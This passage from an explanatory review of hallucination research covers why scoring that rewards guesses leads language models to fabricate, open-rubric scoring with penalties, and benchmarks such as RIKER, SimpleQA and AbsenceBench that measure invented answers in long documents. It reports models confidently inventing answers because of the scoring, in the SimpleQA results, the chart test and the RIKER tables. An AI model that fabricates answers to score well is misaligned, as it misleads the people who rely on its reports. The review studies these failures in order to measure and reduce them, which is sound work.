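The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is an error that the classifier accepts. The model gives such an error a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than 1/|E| to err but only 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, which gives the factor of 2. The second is a valid text that the classifier rejects. If the model is calibrated, it gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as P does. The valid texts among them can hold at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so errors hold the rest.

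An invented example shows how tight the bound can be. There are 1,000 people, and each text states one person's birthday, so 1,000 texts are valid and 364,000 are errors. All valid texts are equally likely under P. The model has learned 500 birthdays and gives each the correct probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining half of its probability evenly over every possible date for the other 500 people. Each of those statements gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the 500 true ones. Those true statements make up a quarter of the test items, so err_iiv is 0.25. With δ at zero, the bound implies that at least 49.7% of the model's output is wrong, compared with an actual figure of 49.9%.

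The model could avoid these errors by stating only the birthdays it has learned. But then it would give zero probability to the other 500 true statements, and its training loss would be infinite. δ would rise to 0.5, and the bound would no longer require any errors. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of all texts above the threshold by a constant and rescaling.

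For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is estimated to be at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The number of facts seen once indicates how many more the model has never seen, just as a naturalist who keeps recording species only once can expect to find new ones. If 20% of 100 million training examples contain birthdays that appear only once, correction terms lower the bound by about two percentage points, so a calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. The result holds even if the training data include many honest "I don't know" answers. For national capitals, which appear in training many times, the bound is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

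### How scoring rewards a guess

Post-training could teach the model to abstain on birthdays it hasn't learned. Whether developers want that depends on how they score the model. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. For example, if a model's best guess at a rent has a 5% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.05 points on average, while abstaining scores zero.

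Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from four popular leaderboards, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave virtually no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Even there, a fabricated answer could score higher than an abstention.

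The effect on rankings is visible in two OpenAI models that the researchers ran on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with no documents attached. They ran each model once as usual and once with an added line saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Added instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
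| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini even though it gives wrong answers more than three times as often. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining on nearly all the questions it had previously declined, which added about 6 percentage points of right answers and 56 of wrong ones. Only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so most of its abstentions had been appropriate.

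The paper argues that developers decide which model, training data or method to keep by its accuracy, even though they can also look at the error rate. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with a review of how tests are scored, not with records of developers' decisions.

### A penalty that makes abstention pay

The old remedy, familiar from school exams, is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has probability q of being right can expect

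q − L × (1 − q)

This is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). If t is the threshold at which answering should begin to pay, solving t = L/(1 + L) for L gives

L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so it should answer. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A scorer can get the same threshold without negative marks by giving 0.75 points for an abstention and 0 for an error.

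No single threshold suits every use. The housing company might accept a 60% chance of being right in a first draft that someone will check, but want 99% in a letter to a tenant. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a wrong answer below no answer, but don't specify by how much. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" evaluation, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. A model can then adjust how readily it abstains, and testing it with several penalties for wrong answers can show whether it does. When the penalty is zero, guessing is the best strategy under the stated rule, so a model that normally abstains can guess too and not lose points for its usual caution.

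### Trying open rubrics on four models

The *Nature* experiment tested which scoring rules would lead a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with four commercial models in February 2026. For the first two score columns in the table, they left the scoring rule out of the questions. For the last two, they included it, worded as a reward for abstaining that is equivalent to the penalty. The rate in the "Wrong" column is the accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1.

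| Model | Method | Right (accuracy) | Wrong | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Single answer | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Agreement check | 61% | 9% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | Single answer | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Agreement check | 42% | 14% | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | Single answer | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
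| Grok 4 | Agreement check | 36% | 15% | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Single answer | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agreement check | 34% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds but lowered its accuracy by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

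Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than from stating it. The check also scored better with an unstated penalty of 1, and by wider margins for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude. At a stated penalty of zero, the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Those results show that a second attempt can improve accuracy a little, but they don't measure how well the model abstains.

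Stating the rule made the models abstain more as the penalty rose, and it raised GPT-5's single-answer score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. But they still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. The experiment trained no models, so it shows which method a given scoring rule would favour, but not how much less a model would fabricate if its developer had used that rule all along.

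Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. Someone asking about Reyes's rent, for example, won't add that a wrong answer loses three points.

### When the answer may be in the input

The results for birthdays don't carry over directly to the leases, because reading a rent from a lease follows a rule that a model can learn. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that their error analysis also covers models that search and retrieve. The general bound can cover them if E contains the answers that the leases don't support, but it is high only if the model often fails to tell supported answers from unsupported ones. With a single lease, the model may almost never fail at this, in which case the bound doesn't imply any errors. The bound could be substantial with 300 leases, because the model may fail to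 find the right lease among similar ones. Nobody has estimated the bound for inputs like these.

The version of the theorem that includes prompts also assumes that prompts follow the same distribution in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that one may expect even higher error rates when it fails. Their account and the argument about P and Q support each other on this point.

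The argument about guessing changes more, because it assumes that an abstention always scores zero. A test on documents can count "no lease names him" as the right answer about Reyes, so even plain right-or-wrong scoring can favour abstention. The *Nature* paper mentions a test called BBQ in which many questions have "I don't know" as the listed answer.

Suppose that, after reading the bundle, a model estimates a probability a that the bundle contains the answer and a probability r that, if it does, the model's own answer is right. Answering is then right with probability a × r, and abstaining is right with probability 1 − a. Answering has the higher expected score when a > 1/(1 + r). With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the condition becomes a > 4/(1 + 4r).

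| Chance the figure is right if the answer is there (r) | Answer if a exceeds, no penalty | Answer if a exceeds, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 87% |
| 60% | 63% | Never |

The share of unanswerable questions in training affects a, the model's estimate of the chance that the answer exists. If 99% of the training questions about long documents had an answer, a model that has fitted those data starts with an estimate of 99%. Only strong evidence of absence would bring it below 63%, and that evidence is hard to get from a long input. A model that finds no lease for Reyes in the bundle may have missed it. If the model often misses things, failing to find a lease is weak evidence that there isn't one, so a guess based on a near-match can look worthwhile.

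### Partial evidence

Retrieval systems raise the same problem on a smaller scale. They search a collection and give the model only the passages that seem relevant, which may contain all, some or none of the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille that weekend. This test needs only the question and the context, not a particular answer to check, so a system could apply it before answering.

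The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each context as sufficient or insufficient, after it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested models on about 1,450 questions from three public datasets, with contexts of up to 6,000 tokens. In Musique, one of the datasets, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, even though the questions came from the standard subset classed as answerable.

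Adding context made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without context and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini's 100% looks more like a reaction to the prompt than a judgement about each question. Some decline is appropriate, since the context answers many of the questions. It is worrying, though, that the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident, but they didn't test this directly.

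Their results also show why guessing from partial evidence can be worthwhile. With insufficient context, the strongest models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the question allowed only two answers. In other cases they combined a fact from the context with one learned in training. For example, one question asked which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The context listed actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to supply the role from memory. Right-or-wrong scoring gives such an answer full credit, although the input doesn't support it. A model has less scope to do this with the lease bundle, because it can't have learned a private tenant's rent in training. It can still work out part of an answer, such as the usual rent in Reyes's building,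 and guess the rest.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the original answers. The models often gave more correct answers afterwards, but they still hallucinated more than they abstained. Fine-tuning could make one of them, Mistral 3, abstain more often, but it then gave fewer correct answers. A separate filter worked better. It combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and withheld answers that scored too low. The share of correct answers among those it let through rose by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model. The contexts were much shorter than a lease bundle and the models date from 2024, so these rates don't show how current models perform on long inputs.

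### Signals that an answer is missing

OpenAI's August 2025 announcement of GPT-5 describes a test in which the company removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. These are the company's own measurements. A long input can't explain o3's errors on this test, since a missing chart should be far easier to notice than a missing lease among 300.

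A model might fail to detect that something is missing, or it might detect this and answer anyway. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using questions that have no valid answer under the rules of mathematics or programming. For example, a model answered 0 when asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Du and Hu compared such questions with closely matched answerable ones in 11 open-weight models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

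Before the models began to answer, their internal states already contained information about whether a prompt was answerable. A single direction computed from those states separated impossible prompts from answerable ones. When prompts were scored along that direction, a random impossible prompt ranked above a random answerable one about 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

They then compared this direction with the one linked to refusing harmful requests. The cosine between the two averaged 0.087, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. So the signal of impossibility was almost unconnected to the models' trained way of declining requests. The two were already separate before instruction tuning in the six pairs of models they checked, which suggests that post-training failed to link the signal to refusal rather than breaking an existing link.

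To test for a causal effect, they added the impossibility direction to a model's internal state during generation. In Mistral 7B, this made the model treat answerable questions as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than a random change of the same size did. Subtracting the direction made the model answer impossible questions it had previously flagged 38 to 44 points more often than the random change did. Other models responded less consistently, and Qwen3-14B showed no strong effect on mathematics whether the direction was added or subtracted. Other language models helped assign the labels used for these figures, and a person reviewed only the uncertain cases.

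The result was weaker for questions about missing information. Du and Hu also used passages from SQuAD 2.0, paired with questions the passages don't answer. Four models abstained on 0, 1, 4 and 2 of roughly 50 such questions each, too few to test whether subtracting the direction would remove abstentions. Adding the direction on answerable questions had an effect of only 4 to 24 points. The models may lack a usable signal for "the passage doesn't say", or this method may miss it. The failure is still striking because models are unlikely to lose track of the evidence in passages only a few paragraphs long.

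### Whether the architecture is to blame

Some researchers think there is a more basic cause than how models are scored. They argue that a model that can't tell whether it found the right lease will make errors whatever the incentive, and that attention doesn't automatically indicate when nothing matched. Kalai and colleagues cite a related theoretical result by others. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

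An example in the *Nature* paper seems to support this side. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence starting with "He", it uses only "out of" both times, so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, and no penalty would give it access to the first word.

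However, that proof doesn't allow the model to abstain. A trigram model that could say "I don't know" could avoid every error here, but only by giving no correct answers. In its summary of the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI likewise argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The theoretical limit on generalisation also matters less for the leases, because the company wants the supported answer or an admission that there isn't one, rather than the full range of valid texts.

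Architecture and incentives therefore have different effects. Architecture affects how well a model can tell whether the lease is present or only a near-match is, which determines how many correct answers it must give up to avoid a given number of fabrications. Incentives influence how many it actually gives up. The SimpleQA results show that this number can change a lot without any change to the weights, since one added line removed nearly all of GPT-5-mini's abstentions. The results also give the sceptics some support, because four strong models still answered too often when offered 75% of the credit for abstaining. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" also didn't fix the models in the retrieval study.

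Neither side has run the most useful experiment, which would train two copies of a model on the same long documents and unanswerable questions, but penalise errors in only one. If the penalised copy fabricated less on single leases but lost most of its correct answers on bundles of 300, the main obstacle would be the model's difficulty in telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones in long inputs. If it fabricated less on both and kept its correct answers, the main cause would be the scoring.

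## Measuring fabrication with questions whose answers are known

To count fabrications, a tester has to know which questions the input can't answer. With 300 real leases, the tester has to read every one to confirm that none names Daniel Reyes, and repeat the check for every other question about something absent. A tester who generates the documents from a database of invented facts, as in RIKER, can skip the reading because the database shows which names and details are missing.

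### What retrieval tests miss

Many long-context tests, including needle-in-a-haystack tests, ask only about facts that are in the input, so they don't measure what a model does when the fact is missing. Suppose we ask each of four models 100 questions about the leases, 90 with an answer in the documents and 10 without.

| Behaviour | Right on the 90 | Fabrications on the 10 | Right on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
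| Finds every fact, abstains when there is none | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Finds every fact, always gives an answer | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Finds four facts in five, otherwise abstains | 72 | 0 | 82 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A retrieval test with only the 90 answerable questions gives the first two models the same score, although one invents a rent for every missing tenant. Including the ten unanswerable questions and scoring all 100 together helps only a little, because the model that always answers still beats the cautious one by 90 to 82. Evaluators have to report the fabrication rate separately, but that rate isn't enough alone, since the model that always abstains has the same perfect rate as the model that makes no mistakes.

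### How RIKER builds its documents and questions

RIKER's database records each lease's parties, dates and amounts, and which clauses it contains or lacks. Templates turn each record into a document, varying the section order, the standard wording and the tone, from formal to casual. Roig used templates instead of a language model to write the text, partly because models that generate their own test data can introduce biases. The database also provides answers to questions that no single document can answer, such as how much rent a landlord collected in a given month.

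The questions come in twelve levels, which Roig groups into four overlapping metrics.

| Metric | Levels | Example | What an error can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 1–4 | What is the monthly rent in this lease? | A wrong answer or a needless abstention |
| Aggregation | 5–10 | How many leases were active in a given quarter? | A missed document, a wrong sum or a lost thread |
| Fabrication | 11–12 | What is the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause? | An invented answer |
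| Faithfulness | 1–4 and 11–12 | Any of the grounding or fabrication questions | Either kind of error |

A program compares each reply with the answer key, so the same reply always gets the same score and the test needs no judge.

Faithfulness is the least useful of the four, because it depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. In the first RIKER study, about half the questions concerned a single document and a tenth were unanswerable. Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.0% on grounding and 75.0% on faithfulness at 32,000 tokens (32K), even though it fabricated answers to 39.8% of the unanswerable questions. In Roig's larger follow-up, the same model scored 90.0% on grounding but only 68.5% on faithfulness. The follow-up's faithfulness scores are simple averages of grounding and fabrication resistance, which implies that the two kinds of question were equally common.

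### The first results

Roig tested 33 models at 32K, 24 of them at 128K and 11 at 200K. Each model answered every question eight times. GLM-4.5 had the highest overall accuracy at 32K (94.7%), and Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest at 128K (88.5%) and 200K (77.6%). The table shows five of the models that Roig tested at all three lengths. Each cell gives the percentages at 32K, 128K and 200K, in that order.

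| Model | Grounding | Aggregation | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4, 94.0, 88.8 | 92.6, 80.8, 59.6 | 40.9, 9.6, 15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2, 92.3, 83.5 | 95.5, 75.5, 55.5 | 34.1, 20.0, 24.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 84.5, 87.6, 81.4 | 86.6, 70.6, 55.2 | 6.8, 15.8, 24.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.6, 83.4, 75.5 | 87.5, 51.9, 46.9 | 28.4, 47.1, 48.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.6, 91.4, 47.3 | 86.6, 69.1, 19.6 | 10.2, 22.9, 78.6 |

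Aggregation scores fell steeply for all five, which is unsurprising because a count is wrong if the model misses one lease, and the longer collections contain more leases to miss. Fabrication did not consistently worsen with length. Seven of the 11 models fabricated less at 200K than at 32K, although Roig concludes that most models fabricate more in longer inputs.

Qwen3-Next-80B's fabrication rate fell the most, from 40.9% at 32K to 9.6% at 128K. Roig attributes this to the small number of questions at 32K, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. The eight runs at that length repeated the same 11 questions, a tenth of the full 110, so 40.9% corresponds to 36 fabrications in 88 answers. Repeating questions adds little information about how the model would handle other ones, and with a sample of 11, the standard error is about 15 percentage points.

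Roig also gave ten of the models four larger sets of questions, each with 150 unanswerable ones. According to the paper's text, this experiment used the 128K documents, but its table of experiments lists them as 32K. The token count works out to about 27,500 per question, which matches the 32K collection. If the table is correct, there are three estimates of each model's fabrication rate at 32K.

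| Model | First study, 11 questions | Larger sets, 600 questions | Follow-up study, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 12.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8% | 38.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 19.9% | 7.0% |

Qwen3-Next-80B's rate halved with more questions and was lower still in the follow-up, so the fall between 32K and 128K was probably due to the small sample. The last column somewhat understates typical fabrication rates because it gives each model's lowest rate at any temperature and on any hardware. In Roig's follow-up, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 14.4% of the unanswerable questions on one group of servers and 6.4% to 8.4% on another. Roig suspects that the groups ran different versions of the software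 that serves the model.

### Fabrication by length in the larger study

The follow-up used 172 billion tokens, about eight times as many as the first study, and asked many more questions at each length. It tested 35 open-weight models at four temperatures, with eight runs of each configuration. The rates below are again each model's lowest.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
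| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507 version) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | – |
| Median of the 11 models tested at every length | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

This is better evidence that context length affects fabrication. All 11 models fabricated more at 200K than at 32K, though Qwen3-4B's increase was less than a point. All of the rise in the median came after 128K. Between 32K and 128K, 19 of 26 models got worse and seven got better.

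Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell by about eight points, but Roig notes that the model also lost much of its grounding. A model that abstains more often in general will fabricate less, but it will also find fewer of the answers that are in the text. GLM 4.7 is an exception. Between 32K and 128K, its fabrication rate fell by six points while its overall accuracy fell by only 3.2, the smallest loss of any model. But at 200K it fabricated on nearly half the unanswerable questions, and a test that stopped at 128K would have missed this.

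Roig reports that no model stayed below 10% at 200K, but that test covered 11 models and left out GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rates at the shorter lengths. Of the five models below 10% at 128K, only Qwen3-Next-80B was tested at 200K. The 11 models also come from just three families, with seven versions of Qwen3, two of GLM and two of Llama 4.

These questions have no supporting evidence in the documents, so losing evidence can't explain the rise with length. The rise fits the idea that when a model often misses things, a failed search is only weak evidence that the answer is absent, which makes guessing more likely. It also fits the conjecture that long training examples rarely lack an answer. RIKER can't separate these explanations, partly because its collections differ in more than length. In the first study, the 32K collection had ten leases and the 200K collection had 60, so the longer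 one also had more rents that a model could wrongly attach to a tenant who isn't in the leases. Padding the ten leases with unrelated text would show how much length contributes by itself.

### Finding facts and declining to invent them

At a context length of 32K tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts, with grounding scores of 91.5% and 90.2%, but their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. A retrieval test alone would not have shown this difference. Across the study, the 21 models with grounding scores above 88% had fabrication rates from 2% to 53%.

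Roig calls finding facts and avoiding fabrication distinct and weakly correlated abilities. The evidence supports the distinction well, but the correlation between grounding and fabrication is about −0.7 across the 35 models at 32K, which isn't weak. Models that found more facts generally invented fewer, and the seven with the lowest fabrication rates all had grounding above 91%. A model's retrieval score gives a buyer some idea of its fabrication rate, but an estimate based on that score alone could be wrong by 40 points.

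The study also compares each model with a baseline on which the grounding and fabrication rates add up to 100%, such as 90% grounding with 10% fabrication, and labels models near that line "well-calibrated". This isn't calibration in the usual sense, since the study doesn't measure the models' confidence. The two rates also need not add up to 100%, because they come from separate sets of questions, and a model could score perfectly on one set while failing the other completely.

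Fabrication rates varied more consistently with model family than with model size. Llama 3.1 fabricated answers to 40.0% of the unanswerable questions with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion. Qwen3-Next-80B, though much smaller than the largest Llama model, fabricated answers to only 7.0%. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training aimed specifically at it. That agrees with Kalai and colleagues' account of incentives, but it remains an inference because Roig had no information about how the developers trained these models.

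### Temperature

Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. Many people set it to zero for factual work because they believe randomness causes errors.

Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations. One of the higher temperatures gave the least fabrication in 53%, and Roig concludes from this that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

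The 53% result is no evidence that raising the temperature helps, because three higher settings were compared with one lower one. If temperature had no effect, one of the three higher settings would come first about 75% of the time by chance. The safest reading is that temperature makes little difference to fabrication. Its effect on overall accuracy was also small, rarely more than three points for any one model, while accuracy differed between models by more than 70 points.

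Temperature had a much clearer effect on endless repetition. At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses the most probable token and can repeat itself until it reaches the output limit. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14.1% of its answers at zero and 2.1% at 1.0. GLM 4.7's rate at 200K fell from 2.6% to 0.05%. Such failures are easy to spot, unlike an invented rent, but they are a good reason not to default to zero with long inputs.

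### Scattered facts and instructions not to invent

RIKER measures how often models fabricate but does not test whether a better prompt would stop them. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested this in *Not All Needles Are Found* on four commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, ChatGPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* condensed to various lengths. Each quiz had 30 questions, which asked for either a stated fact, a simple inference or information that was absent from the text.

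The standard prompt included an instruction to give the most logical answer the model could clearly infer if the story didn't state one, but it offered no explicit way to abstain. The second prompt kept that instruction and added a reply to use when the story neither stated nor implied the answer. It also prohibited assumptions and ended with "Don't make it up." The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of allowing abstention and demanding it. A milder prompt that only allowed it might have worked differently.

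The table below shows the results when the input filled each model's whole context window and the facts were together in one paragraph. Each cell lists the result for the standard prompt first, then for the stricter prompt.

| Model | Stated facts found | Fabrication rate | Found minus fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99%, 97% | 14%, 14% | 85, 83 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89%, 72% | 27%, 10% | 62, 62 |
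| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 68%, 67% | 22%, 23% | 46, 44 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99%, 97% | 16%, 13% | 83, 84 |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of correct answers a "safety tax". At this length, only ChatGPT-5-mini lost many, dropping 17 points on stated facts and 20 on inferences. The stricter prompt changed almost nothing for Claude and Gemini, including the fabrication rate it was meant to reduce. DeepSeek fabricated slightly less and lost few correct answers.

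The last column subtracts the fabrication rate from the share of facts found. The difference is 100 for a perfect model, and zero for a model that always abstains or one that finds every fact but also answers every unanswerable question. ChatGPT-5-mini's difference stayed at 62, so the prompt made the model more reluctant to answer but no better at telling present facts from absent ones. Averaged over all input lengths, however, its difference rose from about 70 to 80, so the prompt did help with shorter inputs. The subtraction treats missing a fact and fabricating an answer as equally bad, but whether they are depends on the use.

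In the second part of the experiment, the researchers filled the window again but scattered ten facts through it, following one of nine distributions at a time. The uniform distribution spread the facts evenly. The normal and Lorentzian distributions concentrated them near the middle, and the arcsine distribution put most of them near the two ends. The other five were the exponential and Rayleigh distributions, their reversed versions, and a mixture with two peaks. The averages below use the standard prompt.

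| Model | Stated facts, one paragraph | Stated facts, scattered | Inferences, one paragraph | Inferences, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 81% | 98% | 88% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89% | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 68% | 34% | 48% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 98% | 92% | 79% |

Scattering the facts lowered nearly every score, which is a concern for anyone whose question has an answer spread over several leases. The paper's most dramatic result is less convincing. ChatGPT-5-mini found all ten facts under the arcsine distribution and none under the Lorentzian one, and the researchers report that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 times. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but each distribution had only one quiz per prompt, and the model answered all 30 questions in a single reply. If the model treated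 the facts as absent early in that reply, every later answer could have followed from that. Several runs of each quiz would be needed to show whether the difference is reliable.

The Lorentzian quiz also shows that a low fabrication rate can be misleading. ChatGPT-5-mini answered none of the stated-fact or inference questions correctly, yet its faithfulness score was 100%. The score measures only whether the model abstained when information was absent, so a model that replied "Not mentioned" to every question would also score 100%. Under the stricter prompt, the same combination of scores appeared for three of the nine distributions. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili advise reading faithfulness only alongside the share of facts found.

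GPT-5-mini graded the answers against a key. Its grades matched a human's on 59 of 60 sampled answers. This is reassuring, but checking a short answer against a key is much easier than checking free text against a long source.

### Noticing what is missing

A model can abstain for the right reason only if it detects that information is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this skill in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and software changes, gave the model both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens.

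The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines the model listed with the share of listed lines that were actually missing. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%. No model exceeded 40.0% on the software changes. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested reached nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software changes.

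Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism, which can select the tokens of an inserted line but has none to select where a line is missing. In support, they found that scores rose by an average of 35.7% when they put a marker wherever a line was missing. But the marker also shows the model where to look, so almost any explanation would predict the improvement. The marker isn't a practical remedy either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check AI-written clinical notes, points out that anyone who could place it would already know what was missing.

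Surprisingly, the models did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suggest that scattered gaps interrupt the model's recall of the original more often than long ones do. Part of the effect may come from the scoring, because five lines wrongly listed as missing lower F1 much more when ten lines are actually missing than when 100 are.

The models in the study are now old. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes a later rerun on 3,278 examples, in which about 93% of the missing lines were recovered. That figure doesn't account for lines wrongly reported as missing, so it can't be compared directly with the F1 scores.

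*AbsenceBench* asks a model to compare two versions of a text and find what is missing from one, so the missing line is always in the original. A model deciding whether any lease names Daniel Reyes has no second version to compare and must search the leases themselves. The results make it more plausible that models handle absence badly in general, but they don't measure fabrication, such as how often a model would invent his rent.

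### How far generated documents can be trusted

Both RIKER papers have a single author, Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI. Neither study includes a model made by Kamiwaza. Another company, Signal65, provided servers. The papers disclose that generative AI drafted most of the text and made the tables from the raw data, with human review. Some errors got through. For example, the first paper's discussion gives GLM-4.6 an accuracy of 26.6% at 200K, while the results table says 34.3%. When the follow-up appeared, nobody had independently replicated the findings with a different test.

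Roig checked that the results don't depend on one particular set of documents. Across four separately generated 128K collections, the overall accuracies of DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each varied by no more than 1.5 points. This shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that the results apply to real leases, because all four collections came from the same templates.

RIKER's documents lack the scanning errors, inconsistent layouts, specialist vocabulary and contradictory clauses found in real ones. Roig describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient, arguing that a system that can't read clean synthetic documents will fail on real ones. Success may not even be necessary, because documents written from templates resemble one another closely, and a model that confuses them might do better with a more varied real collection. RIKER's test distribution may therefore differ from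 Q in ways that make it either easier or harder.

The wording of a question can also affect how often a model fabricates. Some RIKER questions end with an instruction such as "Reply with only the number". This makes grading simple, but it may encourage a model to produce a number when it should say there isn't one. *Not All Needles Are Found* shows that wording can change at least one model's fabrication rate by 17 points. RIKER's rates are therefore most useful for comparing models that answered the same questions.

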